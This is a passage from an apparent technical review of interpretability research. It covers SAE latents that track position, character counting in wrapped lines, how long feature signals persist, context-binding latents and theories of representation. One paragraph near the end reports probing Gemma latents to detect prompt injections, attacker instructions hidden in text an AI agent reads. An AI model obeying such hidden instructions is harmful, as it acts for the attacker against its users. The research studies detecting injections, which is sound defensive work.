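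Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position. This may be right, but they scored each neuron separately and did not account for how strongly it fired. A large model could spread the same positional information over many neurons, each with a score below 0.05.

### Latents for sentences, paragraphs and contexts

In 2025, Sun and colleagues searched the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B for ones that track position, including position within a sentence or paragraph. They ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how far the residual stream pointed along each latent's decoder direction. They computed the *Spearman correlation* $\rho$ between this value and the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. Spearman correlation replaces each value by its rank before correlating, so it measures how consistently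 one quantity rises or falls with the other, whatever the shape of the curve. They counted a latent as tracking sentences, paragraphs or contexts if $\rho$ was above 0.4 or below $-0.4$ for the corresponding distance.

Latents that tracked sentences and paragraphs were prominent before layer 10 of the model's 26, while latents that tracked position in the context appeared throughout. In layer 5, for example, latent 4341 activates most strongly at the beginnings of sentences, especially sentences that introduce a topic. Sun and colleagues point out that position in a sentence is always relevant to the next token, because predicting a full stop depends on it. This could explain why the latents are dense.

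Spearman correlation detects only consistent upward or downward trends. If a latent's value rises up to the middle of the window and then falls symmetrically, its $\rho$ is zero. A neuron that fires at exactly the middle half of positions would also have a $\rho$ of zero, but the mutual information between its firing and position would be 0.69 nats, the maximum. Mutual information based on firing misses a latent that is active on every token but grows steadily stronger. Each of the two studies could therefore have missed features that the other's method would find.

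The sentence and paragraph latents were also hard to tell apart, because newlines usually follow full stops. Latents with a high correlation for one distance tended to have a high correlation for the other. When a latent passed both tests, the overview of latent types by layer counted it as tracking sentences, so the overview probably understates the number of paragraph latents. A *partial correlation* would help here, since it measures the link with one distance after removing what the other distance accounts for. Suppose a latent has a correlation of 0.6 with the distance from the last full stop and 0.5 with the distance from the last newline, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The partial correlation with the newline distance is

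$$\frac{0.5 - 0.6 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.7^2)}} \approx 0.14 ,$$

while the partial correlation with the full-stop distance is 0.40. This latent passes both tests but mostly tracks sentences. Some latents may track a genuine mixture, though, and Sun and colleagues suspect that a latent's direction can combine the two kinds of position.

Researchers inserted artificial newlines into text and found that latent 8680 in layer 5 continued to follow the original paragraphs. They concluded that it tracks real paragraph breaks. The example shows that a newline alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether the latent responds to a change of subject or to a simpler sign of a real break, such as a newline directly after a full stop. Inserting newlines only after full stops in the middle of a paragraph would help distinguish these possibilities.

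### Why the first token is different

The first token of the input is unusual for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Each attention head spreads weights over the current token and the earlier ones, and these weights must add up to 1 even if no earlier token is relevant. In trained models, much of the weight goes to the first token, which is visible from every later position. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. A few entries of its residual-stream vector can also be hundreds of times larger than at other tokens. Because nothing comes before the first token, its vector depends only on the token itself, so if a program puts the same start marker in front of every text, each feature has the same activation there every time.

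One such token per text can distort most of the statistics in the table. Suppose a feature has the value 60 at the first of 1,024 tokens and elsewhere follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its kurtosis is about 620 instead of 3, so it looks extremely selective. Two such features that are independent at all other tokens would have a correlation of about 0.78, just as neurons that share a few large jumps are correlated. A list of the feature's strongest examples would consist entirely of first tokens. Spearman correlation is much less sensitive, because it treats the 60 only as the highest rank.

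Voita and colleagues left out the start marker when they searched for neurons that detect particular tokens, because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. The problem is worse when the inputs are short. Bondielli and colleagues ran the 14,353 sentences of their treebank through Llama-3-8B one at a time, so about one word in 18 is the first word of its input. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, it would be roughly one token in a thousand.

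This matters for parts of speech because some categories start sentences more often than others. Nine of the 12 templates in Bondielli and colleagues' controlled test begin with "I". Only their test with "1." in front of each sentence could therefore separate latents for first words from latents for pronouns. They print one example of the activations moving from "I" to the number, but say that every case they tested behaved the same way.

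These latents seem to track the start of the input rather than the start of the sentence. In the test sentence "1. I saw the cute cat", "I" still starts the sentence proper but no longer starts the input, and the activations moved to the number. This is only a hint, because a model might treat the number as part of the sentence. A researcher who wants to study grammar could reduce the problem by running whole documents and ignoring the first few tokens of each.

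### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents in training data have lines of a fixed maximum width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, though it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. They removed all the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

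The researchers used a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that reads from several layers, with 10 million latents. They averaged each latent's activation at every character count and looked for smooth curves that varied a lot with the count. Ten latents stood out. Each is active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. At most counts, two latents are active together, so their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either range does.

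A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count, accounting for 98.5% of its variance ($R^2 = 0.985$). When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. A linear probe can predict the count from such a curve but misses its turns, just as height shows how far along a spiral staircase someone is but doesn't capture the turning. The researchers argue that a curve in several dimensions avoids the very large values or very small gaps between neighbouring counts that would be needed to fit 150 counts along a line.

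To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace that contains it from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also deleted a random subspace of the same size.

They also changed the count directly. In one prompt with lines of up to 50 characters, the last word ends at character 42, and the next word, " aluminum" with its full stop, takes up ten more. It doesn't fit, so the model predicts a newline. They replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

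$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

They did this at three early layers, for the last word and the one before it, and set the earlier word's count six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line. This is much stronger evidence than the activation curves, because the text stayed the same while the count changed. But it applies to the subspace as a whole and doesn't establish what each of the ten latents does on its own.

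Another test changed the text but not the line length. The attention heads that measure a line normally attend to the previous newline, but in git diffs, a format that lists changes to code, some of them attend to the delimiter "@@" instead. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, these heads attended to both it and the newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. The researchers also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a newline remained the most likely next token, but a few, nearly all related to code or delimiters, badly disrupted the prediction. So these latents can track line length in ordinary prose but still be wrong when the text contains a misleading cue.

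Reading examples would probably not have been enough to identify these latents. Gurnee and colleagues report finding dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, and saw no obvious differences between them until testing them on the wrapped prose. The tests had to vary the line width because, at a single width, the number of characters so far and the number remaining carry the same information. At a width of 50, a latent that fires at character 42 could be tracking the 42 characters so far or the eight remaining. At a width of 100, it would still fire at 42 if it tracked characters so far, but at 92 if it tracked characters remaining. The model has both kinds, along with latents for the line's total width. Even among three latents for roughly characters 20 to 45, one fires at all widths, one responds more on long lines and one responds more near the end of the line.

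T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same character counting in open models, using 1,000 documents all wrapped at 150 characters. Probes for the character count reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 on Gemma 2 9B, 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.36 on GPT-2. Unlike in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best layer was never one of the first two. SAE latents again had hill-shaped curves, including one on Llama that peaked near character 62. Because the documents all had the same line width, the curves can't show whether that latent tracks the 62 characters so far or the 88 or so still to come. T-Tech made no interventions. It also found that automatically written explanations of the latents often missed their link with position.

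GPT-2's weak result fits its poor newline prediction. Even its largest version predicted only 20% of newlines correctly, compared with 64% for the smaller Pythia-410M. T-Tech thinks the difference comes from how much formatted text was in each model's training data. If so, training data partly determines whether a model has latents for position in a line, and results from one model family may not apply to another.

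### Separating position from content

Documents tend to have similar content in the same places. Articles open with titles and definitions and close with references, and source files often begin with licences and imports. A latent that responds to references will therefore fire mostly at late positions and can be mistaken for one that tracks position, or vice versa.

Prefixing text breaks this link. A researcher takes a passage from the start of a document and runs it both as it is and after 1,000 tokens of unrelated text, then does the same with a passage from the end. Here are invented activation frequencies for two latents:

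| Passage | Where it stands | Latent P | Latent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article opening | tokens 1–100 | 80% | 80% |
| Article opening | tokens 1,001–1,100 | 5% | 77% |
| Reference list | tokens 1–100 | 78% | 3% |
| Reference list | tokens 1,001–1,100 | 4% | 2% |

Almost all the text in an ordinary corpus falls in the first and last rows, where latents P and Q behave nearly identically. The other rows show that P tracks position in the context window and Q responds to the way articles begin.

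The prefix should come from several unrelated sources, because a latent could otherwise be responding to the prefix's subject. Even then, adding a prefix both moves the passage to a later position and gives the model more context. In OPT, a researcher can separate these effects by leaving out the prefix and giving the passage the position vectors for 1,001 to 1,100. This doesn't work in models such as Llama and Gemma, where position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens, so adding 1,000 to every position changes nothing.

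For a whole corpus, starting each window at a random point in its document is simpler. Openings and reference lists then appear throughout the window, so document structure can't explain a link between a latent and position in the window. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped the same prose at different widths, which applies the same idea to lines by putting each word at many different character counts.

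English sentences often begin with their subject, so a latent for subjects and a latent for sentence beginnings will often fire on the same word. Adding a single word, such as "Yesterday" before "Cats slept", moves the subject to second place. A latent that tracks sentence beginnings should then fire on "Yesterday", while one that tracks subjects should still fire on "cats". The test works best in the middle of a longer text, where the first word of the sentence isn't also the first token of the input.

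## How long does a feature's signal last as the text goes on?

Nearly every statistic so far, including activation frequency, precision and mutual information, depends on which tokens a feature fires on but not on their order. A text usually keeps to one subject, style or speaker for a while, and a feature that represents one of these should stay active for as long as that subject, style or speaker continues. Measuring how long a feature stays active requires the order of the tokens.

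Here are invented activations for two latents on the same eight tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Latent D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both latents fire on half of the tokens, always with a strength of 4, so their histograms are identical. Their *autocorrelations* are very different. The autocorrelation at *lag* $\tau$ is the correlation between a latent's activations and its own activations $\tau$ tokens later:

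$$r(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-\tau} (a_t - \bar a)(a_{t+\tau} - \bar a)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - \bar a)^2}.$$

Every activation is 2 above or 2 below the mean, so the denominator is $8 \times 4 = 32$. At lag 1, six of latent C's seven pairs of neighbouring activations are on the same side of the mean and one pair is on opposite sides, which gives $(24 - 4)/32 \approx 0.63$. All seven of latent D's pairs are on opposite sides, which gives $-28/32 \approx -0.88$. At lag 2, the values are 0.25 for C and 0.75 for D.

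A sequence is *stationary* if its statistics, including its average, spread and correlation at each lag, are the same at every position. Checking this requires more than one text. A latent with runs like latent C's can be stationary despite its strong autocorrelation if the runs start at random places in a large set of long texts, because its average activation will then be the same at every position. A latent whose run starts at the fifth token of every text isn't stationary, and neither is any latent that tracks position in the context window. For these non-stationary latents, a single autocorrelation per lag averages over positions that behave differently.

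### Do later tokens contain more?

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, looked for non-stationarity in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured autocorrelation as the cosine similarity between a token's whole vector and the vectors 5 to 20 tokens earlier, and found that it varied noticeably with position. For comparison, they replaced the similarity at each lag with its average over all positions. This baseline is constant along the text by construction, so it illustrates stationarity but doesn't show how much variation chance alone would produce.

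They also estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the vectors at each position, meaning roughly how many directions the vectors spread over. They took the vectors $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(M)}$ at the same position in $M$ texts, scaled each to length 1, and computed

$$d = \left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(x^{(i)} \cdot x^{(j)}\big)^2\right]^{-1},$$

which is 1 divided by the average squared cosine similarity between two texts. If that average is 0.01, the dimension is 100. The dimension rose steadily with position. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, it was nearly constant.

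The measure can't distinguish between later vectors containing more concepts, which is how Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise, and texts becoming more different from one another as they go on. Suppose every vector contains exactly one concept, drawn at random from $k$ perpendicular ones. Two texts share a concept with probability $1/k$, so the average squared similarity is $1/k$ and the dimension is $k$. If texts draw on 50 concepts at position 10 and 200 at position 500, the dimension rises from 50 to 200, though each vector still contains only one. Counting how many latents an SAE needs at each position to reach the same reconstruction error would be more direct.

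### What 500 earlier tokens explain

Lubana and colleagues found that the vectors of the 500 preceding tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector. To measure this, they subtracted the average vector, found the combination of the preceding vectors closest to the current one, and calculated how much of the variance across texts these combinations captured.

Any 500 vectors would capture some of it. A vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions span 22% of the dimensions and would explain about 22% of the variance if the variance were spread evenly. For the 4,096 numbers of Llama 3.1 8B, the figure is 12%. But the variance in a language model is usually far from even, and this helps unrelated vectors a lot. Suppose that 80% of Gemma's variance lies in 100 directions and the rest is spread evenly over the other 2,204. If the vectors are Gaussian, 500 of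 them from unrelated texts would capture about 95% of the variance in the main directions and 18% of the remainder:

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.80 .$$

In this invented case, the full 80% appears without dependence on context. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline next to their results, and the gap between the two curves is the evidence that context matters. The 80% is the height of the upper curve, so it includes whatever the baseline accounts for. A good baseline would use 500 vectors from a different text, because they have the same main directions but none of the shared context.

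The projection also uses the current vector to choose the 500 weights, so it measures how well the context can express the vector, which is easier than predicting it. Temporal Feature Analysis, the method they propose, gives a better guide to prediction. It splits each vector into a part built from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. When they trained the first part alone, it explained 40% of the variance on web text, 33% on code and 29% on stories. Even this isn't pure prediction, because the current token helps determine how much weight each earlier token gets. These figures are well below 80%, though a better predictor might explain more.

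In the full method, the part built from earlier tokens makes up about 80% of the reconstruction by vector length. Lubana and colleagues describe this as consistent with the projection result, but the projection measures variance explained, and the same part explains only 11% to 17% of the variance.

### An objective that ignores order

An SAE's training loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that connects one token to the next, so shuffling the tokens in the SAE's training data would not change the total. Latents C and D both have activations that add up to 16, so the basic sparsity penalty is the same for both, even though one is steady and the other flickers.

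Lubana and colleagues put this in Bayesian terms. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable latents, given the data and a prior belief about which activations are likely. The reconstruction error corresponds to the data and the penalty to the prior. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

$$\exp\Big(-\alpha \sum_t \lVert f_t \rVert_1\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\alpha \lVert f_t \rVert_1\big).$$

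A prior that is a product of identical terms, one per token, assumes that the latents at each token are independent of those at every other token and that each token needs about the same number of them. TopK SAEs enforce the second assumption strictly by keeping exactly $k$ latents at every token. BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number over a batch, so the number can vary from token to token.

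The argument is correct, but a prior doesn't force the latents to be independent. The encoder computes each latent from the current vector, so a latent can fire for 100 tokens if the vector points in the same direction throughout. The objective scores a steady latent no better than a flickering one that reconstructs equally well.

Flickering is unavoidable in some conditions. Suppose vectors of length 1 vary within a plane and the SAE can use only one latent per vector. To keep the reconstruction error low, it needs many latents, for instance 12 with decoder directions 30° apart. A vector at 14° activates the latent at 0°, and a vector at 16° activates the latent at 30°. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999 but no active latent in common. If the SAE can use two latents per vector, latents at 0° and 90° reconstruct both vectors exactly, with activations of 0.97 and 0.24 for the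 first and 0.96 and 0.28 for the second.

Lubana and colleagues prove a general version, which they call *support switching*. If the vectors around some point vary in at least as many directions as the SAE has active latents, and the SAE reconstructs them well, then some vectors near that point must activate different sets of latents. Whether this happens often in real SAEs depends on how nearby vectors vary. The intrinsic dimension doesn't measure that local variation, because it is calculated by comparing vectors from different texts.

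They also have some direct evidence from short stories, where they separated the slow variation in Gemma's vectors from the fast variation and measured how similar each was to the latents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part, so their latents reflect fast changes more than slow ones.

When a latent switches off between two neighbouring tokens, what the model represents may hardly have changed. It therefore makes sense to measure how long a signal lasts using both the latent's activation and the residual stream along the latent's decoder direction.

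### The persistence of a single latent

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, take this approach. Let $p_t$ be how far the residual stream at token $t$ points along a latent's decoder direction. The latent's *persistence* at lag $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{E[\,p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{fires at } t\,] - E[\,p\,]}{E[\,p_t \mid \text{fires at } t\,] - E[\,p\,]},$$

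where $E[p]$ is the average over all tokens. Suppose that $p$ averages 1 over the corpus, 5 on tokens where the latent fires, and 2.2 on tokens that come 16 places after a firing. Then $R(16) = 1.2/4 = 0.3$, so 30% of the rise is still there. A persistence of 0 means that the signal has returned to its average.

The measurements covered lags from 1 to 512 for standard SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The texts were natural documents from the Pile and a shuffled control in which consecutive sentences always came from different documents. The control keeps the connections between words within a sentence but removes those between sentences.

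Median persistence fell with lag $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and as $\tau^{-0.87}$ to $\tau^{-0.92}$ in the control. At those rates, persistence at lag 64 is 26% of its value at lag 1 in natural text, but only 2% to 3% in the control. In natural text it was still clearly above zero at lag 512. The pattern was the same for both models and both kinds of SAE. Neither kind's training objective rewards persistence, so the objective can't have produced the difference.

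But this doesn't mean that the model carries the signal forward. A latent for "cancer" fires each time the word appears, and an article about cancer will use the word often. The average projection 64 tokens after a firing would therefore be high even if nothing remained of the signal from the first occurrence. The control removes the later mentions along with the connected context, so it can't show whether the signal lasts or the word is just repeated.

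A researcher could separate them by keeping the later text the same and changing what comes before it. For example, the same recipe could follow a passage about cancer in one input and one about football in another. If the recipe's activations project more strongly onto the "cancer" latent's direction in the first input, the difference must come from the earlier passage. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) saw a hint of this effect. They joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a maths question, and some latents continued to fire in later, unrelated sections. They suggest that the model may retain past context. However, this was one spliced text, with no second version that began differently.

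Luo and colleagues also tested whether a latent's past activations help reconstruct later vectors. They kept the SAE fixed and added each latent's activation from $\tau$ tokens earlier to the reconstruction, with one fitted weight per latent. On held-out documents, at a lag of one token, this removed at most 0.89% of the remaining error on Pythia and about 0.40% on Gemma. At a lag of 16 tokens, the gain on Gemma fell to 0.02%. Activations from shuffled text gave no gain.

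The effect is real but tiny. The Pythia SAE already explains about 93% of the variance, so 0.89% of the remaining error is only about 0.06% of the total variance. This doesn't contradict the persistence results. If an earlier signal is still in the current vector, the SAE can reconstruct it from that vector, and adding the past activation improves the reconstruction very little.

### SAEs that learn a timescale

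The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues gives each latent a memory. At each token, the encoder computes an ordinary sparse activation $a_t$, and a state $h_t$ blends it with the past:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t .$$

The decoder takes $h_t$ as input instead of $a_t$. Each latent has its own $\lambda$, between 0 and 0.999, which training adjusts to improve reconstruction. When a latent stops firing, its state is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each token, so the state's half-life is $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$ tokens.

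| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Where it occurs | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | median latent, Pythia-160M | 0.3 |
| 0.44 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | slowest example given for Pythia-160M | 2.0 |
| 0.92 | slowest example given for Gemma 2 2B | 8.1 |
| 0.999 | maximum allowed | 693 |

Most latents therefore decay quickly, and a few decay more slowly. Luo and colleagues call the 1% with the highest coefficients "slow", but the half-lives show that even their examples of slow latents retain an activation for only a few tokens. Larger models had higher coefficients, but even in Pythia-12B, where the median was 0.34, a typical latent loses more than half of its state in one token.

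The fast examples respond to strings such as "U.S. Pat. No." or to "In" at the start of a sentence. The slow ones respond to topics such as cosmology or population studies of cancer. Slow latents fire on punctuation and conjunctions unusually often for the frequency of those tokens, while fast ones fire disproportionately on nouns. Someone who looked only at parts of speech might mistake a slow latent for a punctuation feature, even though its explanation refers to a topic.

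Bhalla and colleagues decide in advance which latents should be slow. In their Temporal SAE, 20% of the latents form a high-level group, and an extra loss term rewards this group for staying similar between neighbouring tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the group's activations at token $t$ of example $i$, the main part of the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

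where $s$ is cosine similarity and $N$ is the number of examples in the batch. This works like a matching test: given one token's high-level activations, pick the token that came just before it out of $N$ candidates. The candidates from other examples are important because, without them, the group could satisfy the loss by never changing at all.

The smoothness score is the largest change in each latent's activation between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the model's vector, so lower is smoother. On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level group scored 0.10 and the low-level group 0.15, while reconstruction was about as good as in other SAEs. Classifiers also identified the subject of exam questions better from a few of these latents than from a few latents in standard SAEs.

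### How much comes from the method?

Latents trained to be smooth will be smooth, so their smoothness is weak evidence about the model. Bhalla and colleagues also trained latents by comparing each token with a random one from the preceding stretch of text instead of its immediate neighbour. The model was the same, but classifiers using these latents were better at identifying which question a token came from (by 0.11) and worse at identifying its part of speech (by 0.10).

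The labels "high-level" and "low-level" may also not match how long signals last. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that persistence didn't clearly separate the two groups. On Pythia-160M, their high-level group was less smooth than the low-level one (0.18 against 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported the reverse for the same model (0.09 against 0.17).

The Persistent SAE isn't trained directly for smoothness, but its averaging creates some. If the activations $a_t$ were noise, independent at every token, the state would still have an autocorrelation of $\lambda^\tau$ at lag $\tau$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, that is 0.35 at lag 10. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the slow states are smooth partly by construction, and they report scores before and after averaging. On Gemma, the activations scored 0.26 before averaging, and the resulting slow states scored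 0.03. Standard latents scored about 0.14, so the activations were more erratic than standard latents before they were averaged.

Averaging can also help to track a subject that no single vector represents well. Each word in a biology passage is weak evidence of biology, and a running average adds this evidence up outside the model, much as a spam filter adds up suspicious words. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to predict the current subject from the latents:

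| Latents | ROC-AUC with 1% of latents | ROC-AUC with all latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Standard SAE, averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest latents first | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Plain averaging of the standard latents did best when all latents were available. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates the information in a small group of latents while still reconstructing well. This helps find the latents, but it isn't evidence that the model itself keeps a running record of the subject.

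Some results suggest that the learned coefficients reflect the model, or at least the text. The coefficients barely depended on their starting values, with medians between 0.134 and 0.142 across five initialisations. Training on windows of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15. Latents with higher coefficients were also more persistent in the residual stream, which the averaging doesn't alter.

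Luo and colleagues also tested latents on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They had Gemma 2 2B read records of such attacks, trained a probe to detect an injection at the injection's last token, and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Accuracy fell towards chance for standard and fast latents, but slow latents retained a clearer signal. The decaying state can't explain much of this, because even with $\lambda = 0.99$ only 3% of a state would be left after 350 tokens, and the Gemma examples have coefficients of 0.92 or less. The slow latents must have kept firing anew, as Luo and colleagues also suggest. The model may have carried information about the injection forward, or the later text may have differed between attacked and normal records.

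### Latents that follow a different idea in each text

Unlike the latents discussed so far, the *context-binding* latents that Sun and colleagues describe may not mean the same thing wherever they fire. They are dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that stay active over long stretches of text, and position doesn't explain this pattern. They come in opposite pairs, and the text often moves to a new topic or entity when one member of a pair stops firing and the other starts.

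Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 are one such pair. In one text, the first seemed to track facts about a casino and the second the search for a buyer. In another, they seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions act as registers, which mark whichever idea is current and have no fixed meaning.

Their steering test uses this idea. A judge compared the model's steered continuations with passages where each latent of a pair had fired. An unsteered continuation might already resemble one latent's passages more closely, so they counted only the cases where steering changed the judge's verdict. For several pairs, steering reliably changed the verdict in the intended direction.

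For latents 7541 and 2009, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 4% to 71% when the passages came from other texts. A latent with a fixed, recognisable meaning should have been about as easy to match in both cases.

However, a continuation shares its subject and vocabulary with the text it continues, so it is easier to compare with passages from that text, whatever the latent means. Running the same comparison on latents with a known, fixed meaning would show how much of the rise in unclear verdicts comes from this. The pairs could also have a general meaning that the judge didn't recognise. For example, casino facts and healthcare might both be background, while the search for a buyer and the press conference are both current events. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to interpret. Their evidence makes context binding plausible but doesn't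 establish it.

If such latents exist, an average over a corpus will miss them. Here are invented activation frequencies for one, in two texts that each spend half of their tokens on healthcare:

| | Healthcare tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 70% | 10% |
| Text 2 | 10% | 70% |
| Both texts | 40% | 40% |

Within either text, the latent's firing carries 0.205 of a possible 0.693 nats of information about whether the current token concerns healthcare, but it carries none when the texts are pooled. Adding more texts wouldn't help, because the latent would fire more often on healthcare tokens in about half of them and more often on other tokens in the rest. Its strongest examples would also come from many unrelated subjects, which might make it look like noise.

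The remedy is to measure the link within each text and then average the results. Mutual information works because it can't be negative, so opposite patterns don't cancel as correlations would. But topics and latents both tend to stay the same over long runs, and two sequences with only a few changes can easily line up by chance. To see how often this happens, a researcher can shift the latent's activations along the text by a random number of tokens, wrapping those that pass the end back to the beginning, and repeat the calculation. This keeps the long runs almost intact but breaks their alignment with the topics. The labels also have to suit each text, since a fixed list of subjects might not include the search for a casino's buyer. They could instead mark which of the text's own main topics each passage is about.

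## When does a correlation show what a feature represents?

A researcher who finds a latent that fires more often on French text may write that it "represents French". The evidence might support only something weaker. There are at least four claims to choose from:

| Claim about a latent and a property | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It fires more often on text with the property | Firing rates with and without the property, with a confidence interval that allows for whole documents |
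| Its activation predicts the property | Precision and recall on new text with a natural base rate |
| It responds to the property and not to a correlate | Text in which the property and its correlates come apart |
| It represents the property | Signs that the model uses the signal, and a standard by which some firings are mistakes |

A latent can fire more often on a property and still be nearly useless for predicting it. For example, when the invented latent that fired on 2.0% of tokens in legal documents and 1.5% elsewhere is active, the chance that the document is legal rises only from 50% to 57%. A latent can also predict a property well because it responds to something else, as a latent for "the" would predict determiners. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of research on probes, says it is not obvious what we can infer from a successful prediction.

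### Two properties that always occur together

Suppose that every passage of reasoning in a corpus contains the word "wait" and no other passage does. The labels "reasoning" and "contains 'wait'" then apply to exactly the same passages. Precision, mutual information, Cohen's $d$ and similar measures are calculated only from the feature's activations and the labels, so each has the same value for both properties. More passages from the same corpus would not distinguish the two properties, because the labels would match on those passages too.

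If the two labels agree on 99.9% of passages, more text helps slowly, because only the passages where they differ can separate the two properties. When half of the passages contain reasoning, the labels have a correlation of 0.998, and estimating their separate effects takes $1/(1 - 0.998^2) \approx 250$ times as much text as it would if they were uncorrelated. If one passage in 1,000 has the wrong reasoning label, labelling errors alone could also account for every difference, and a larger corpus would contain proportionally more errors.

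What the researcher needs is text that the corpus lacks: reasoning without "wait", and "wait" without reasoning.

### What representation adds to correlation

In philosophy, a "crude causal theory" of representation holds that a symbol represents whatever regularly causes it, as Feser (2010) explains on his blog. Fred Dretske's work starts from correlations of this kind, but he considered the crude version inadequate because it can't account for *misrepresentation*. Under that theory, a smoke alarm that also goes off when someone burns toast would represent "smoke or burnt toast", so going off for toast would not be an error.

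Under the same theory, no latent could ever fire by mistake. When the Arabic-script latent from *Towards Monosemanticity* was barely active, 75% of the tokens were not in Arabic script. Those firings could be mistakes, or the latent could represent something broader than Arabic script, and the correlation would be the same in both cases.

Dretske's solution was to add function. The alarm's job is to indicate smoke, so it makes a mistake when toast sets it off. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith argues that this combination of correlation and function fails, although it points towards a better theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. These functions are usually what natural selection selected the systems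 for. *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the example of a monkey's call, whose content depends on how the monkeys that hear it behave.

On such a theory, a call could be a false alarm most of the time and still mean that a predator is near. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain unreliable representation as an advantage of these theories. Since a representation can be a poor predictor, the stronger of the four claims don't always imply the weaker ones.

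In a language model, the later layers correspond to the monkeys that hear the call. Activation statistics describe only when the signal occurs, so on these theories they can't settle what it represents. SAE latents add a further complication because they are learned approximations of a model, not parts of it, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. The later layers read the residual stream, not the latents' activations, so when a latent fires wrongly, the error may come from the SAE rather than the model.

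Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like these into three criteria for a pattern of activations. The first is that the activations carry information about the property, which a probe can show. If $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the property and $L$ is the probe's average loss on new text (its cross-entropy), then

$$I(Z; h) \ge H(Z) - L .$$

A property that holds half the time has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so if a probe predicts it from the activations $h$ with a loss of 0.2 nats, the activations carry at least 0.49 nats of information about it.

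The model must also *use* this information. Making the activations less informative about the property, without affecting other properties, should make the output worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a model assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are" after "The man with the children". If it loses the information about grammatical number, the two probabilities should move closer together. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" wouldn't count, because the model would still favor the singular.

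Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent the input. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing them to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

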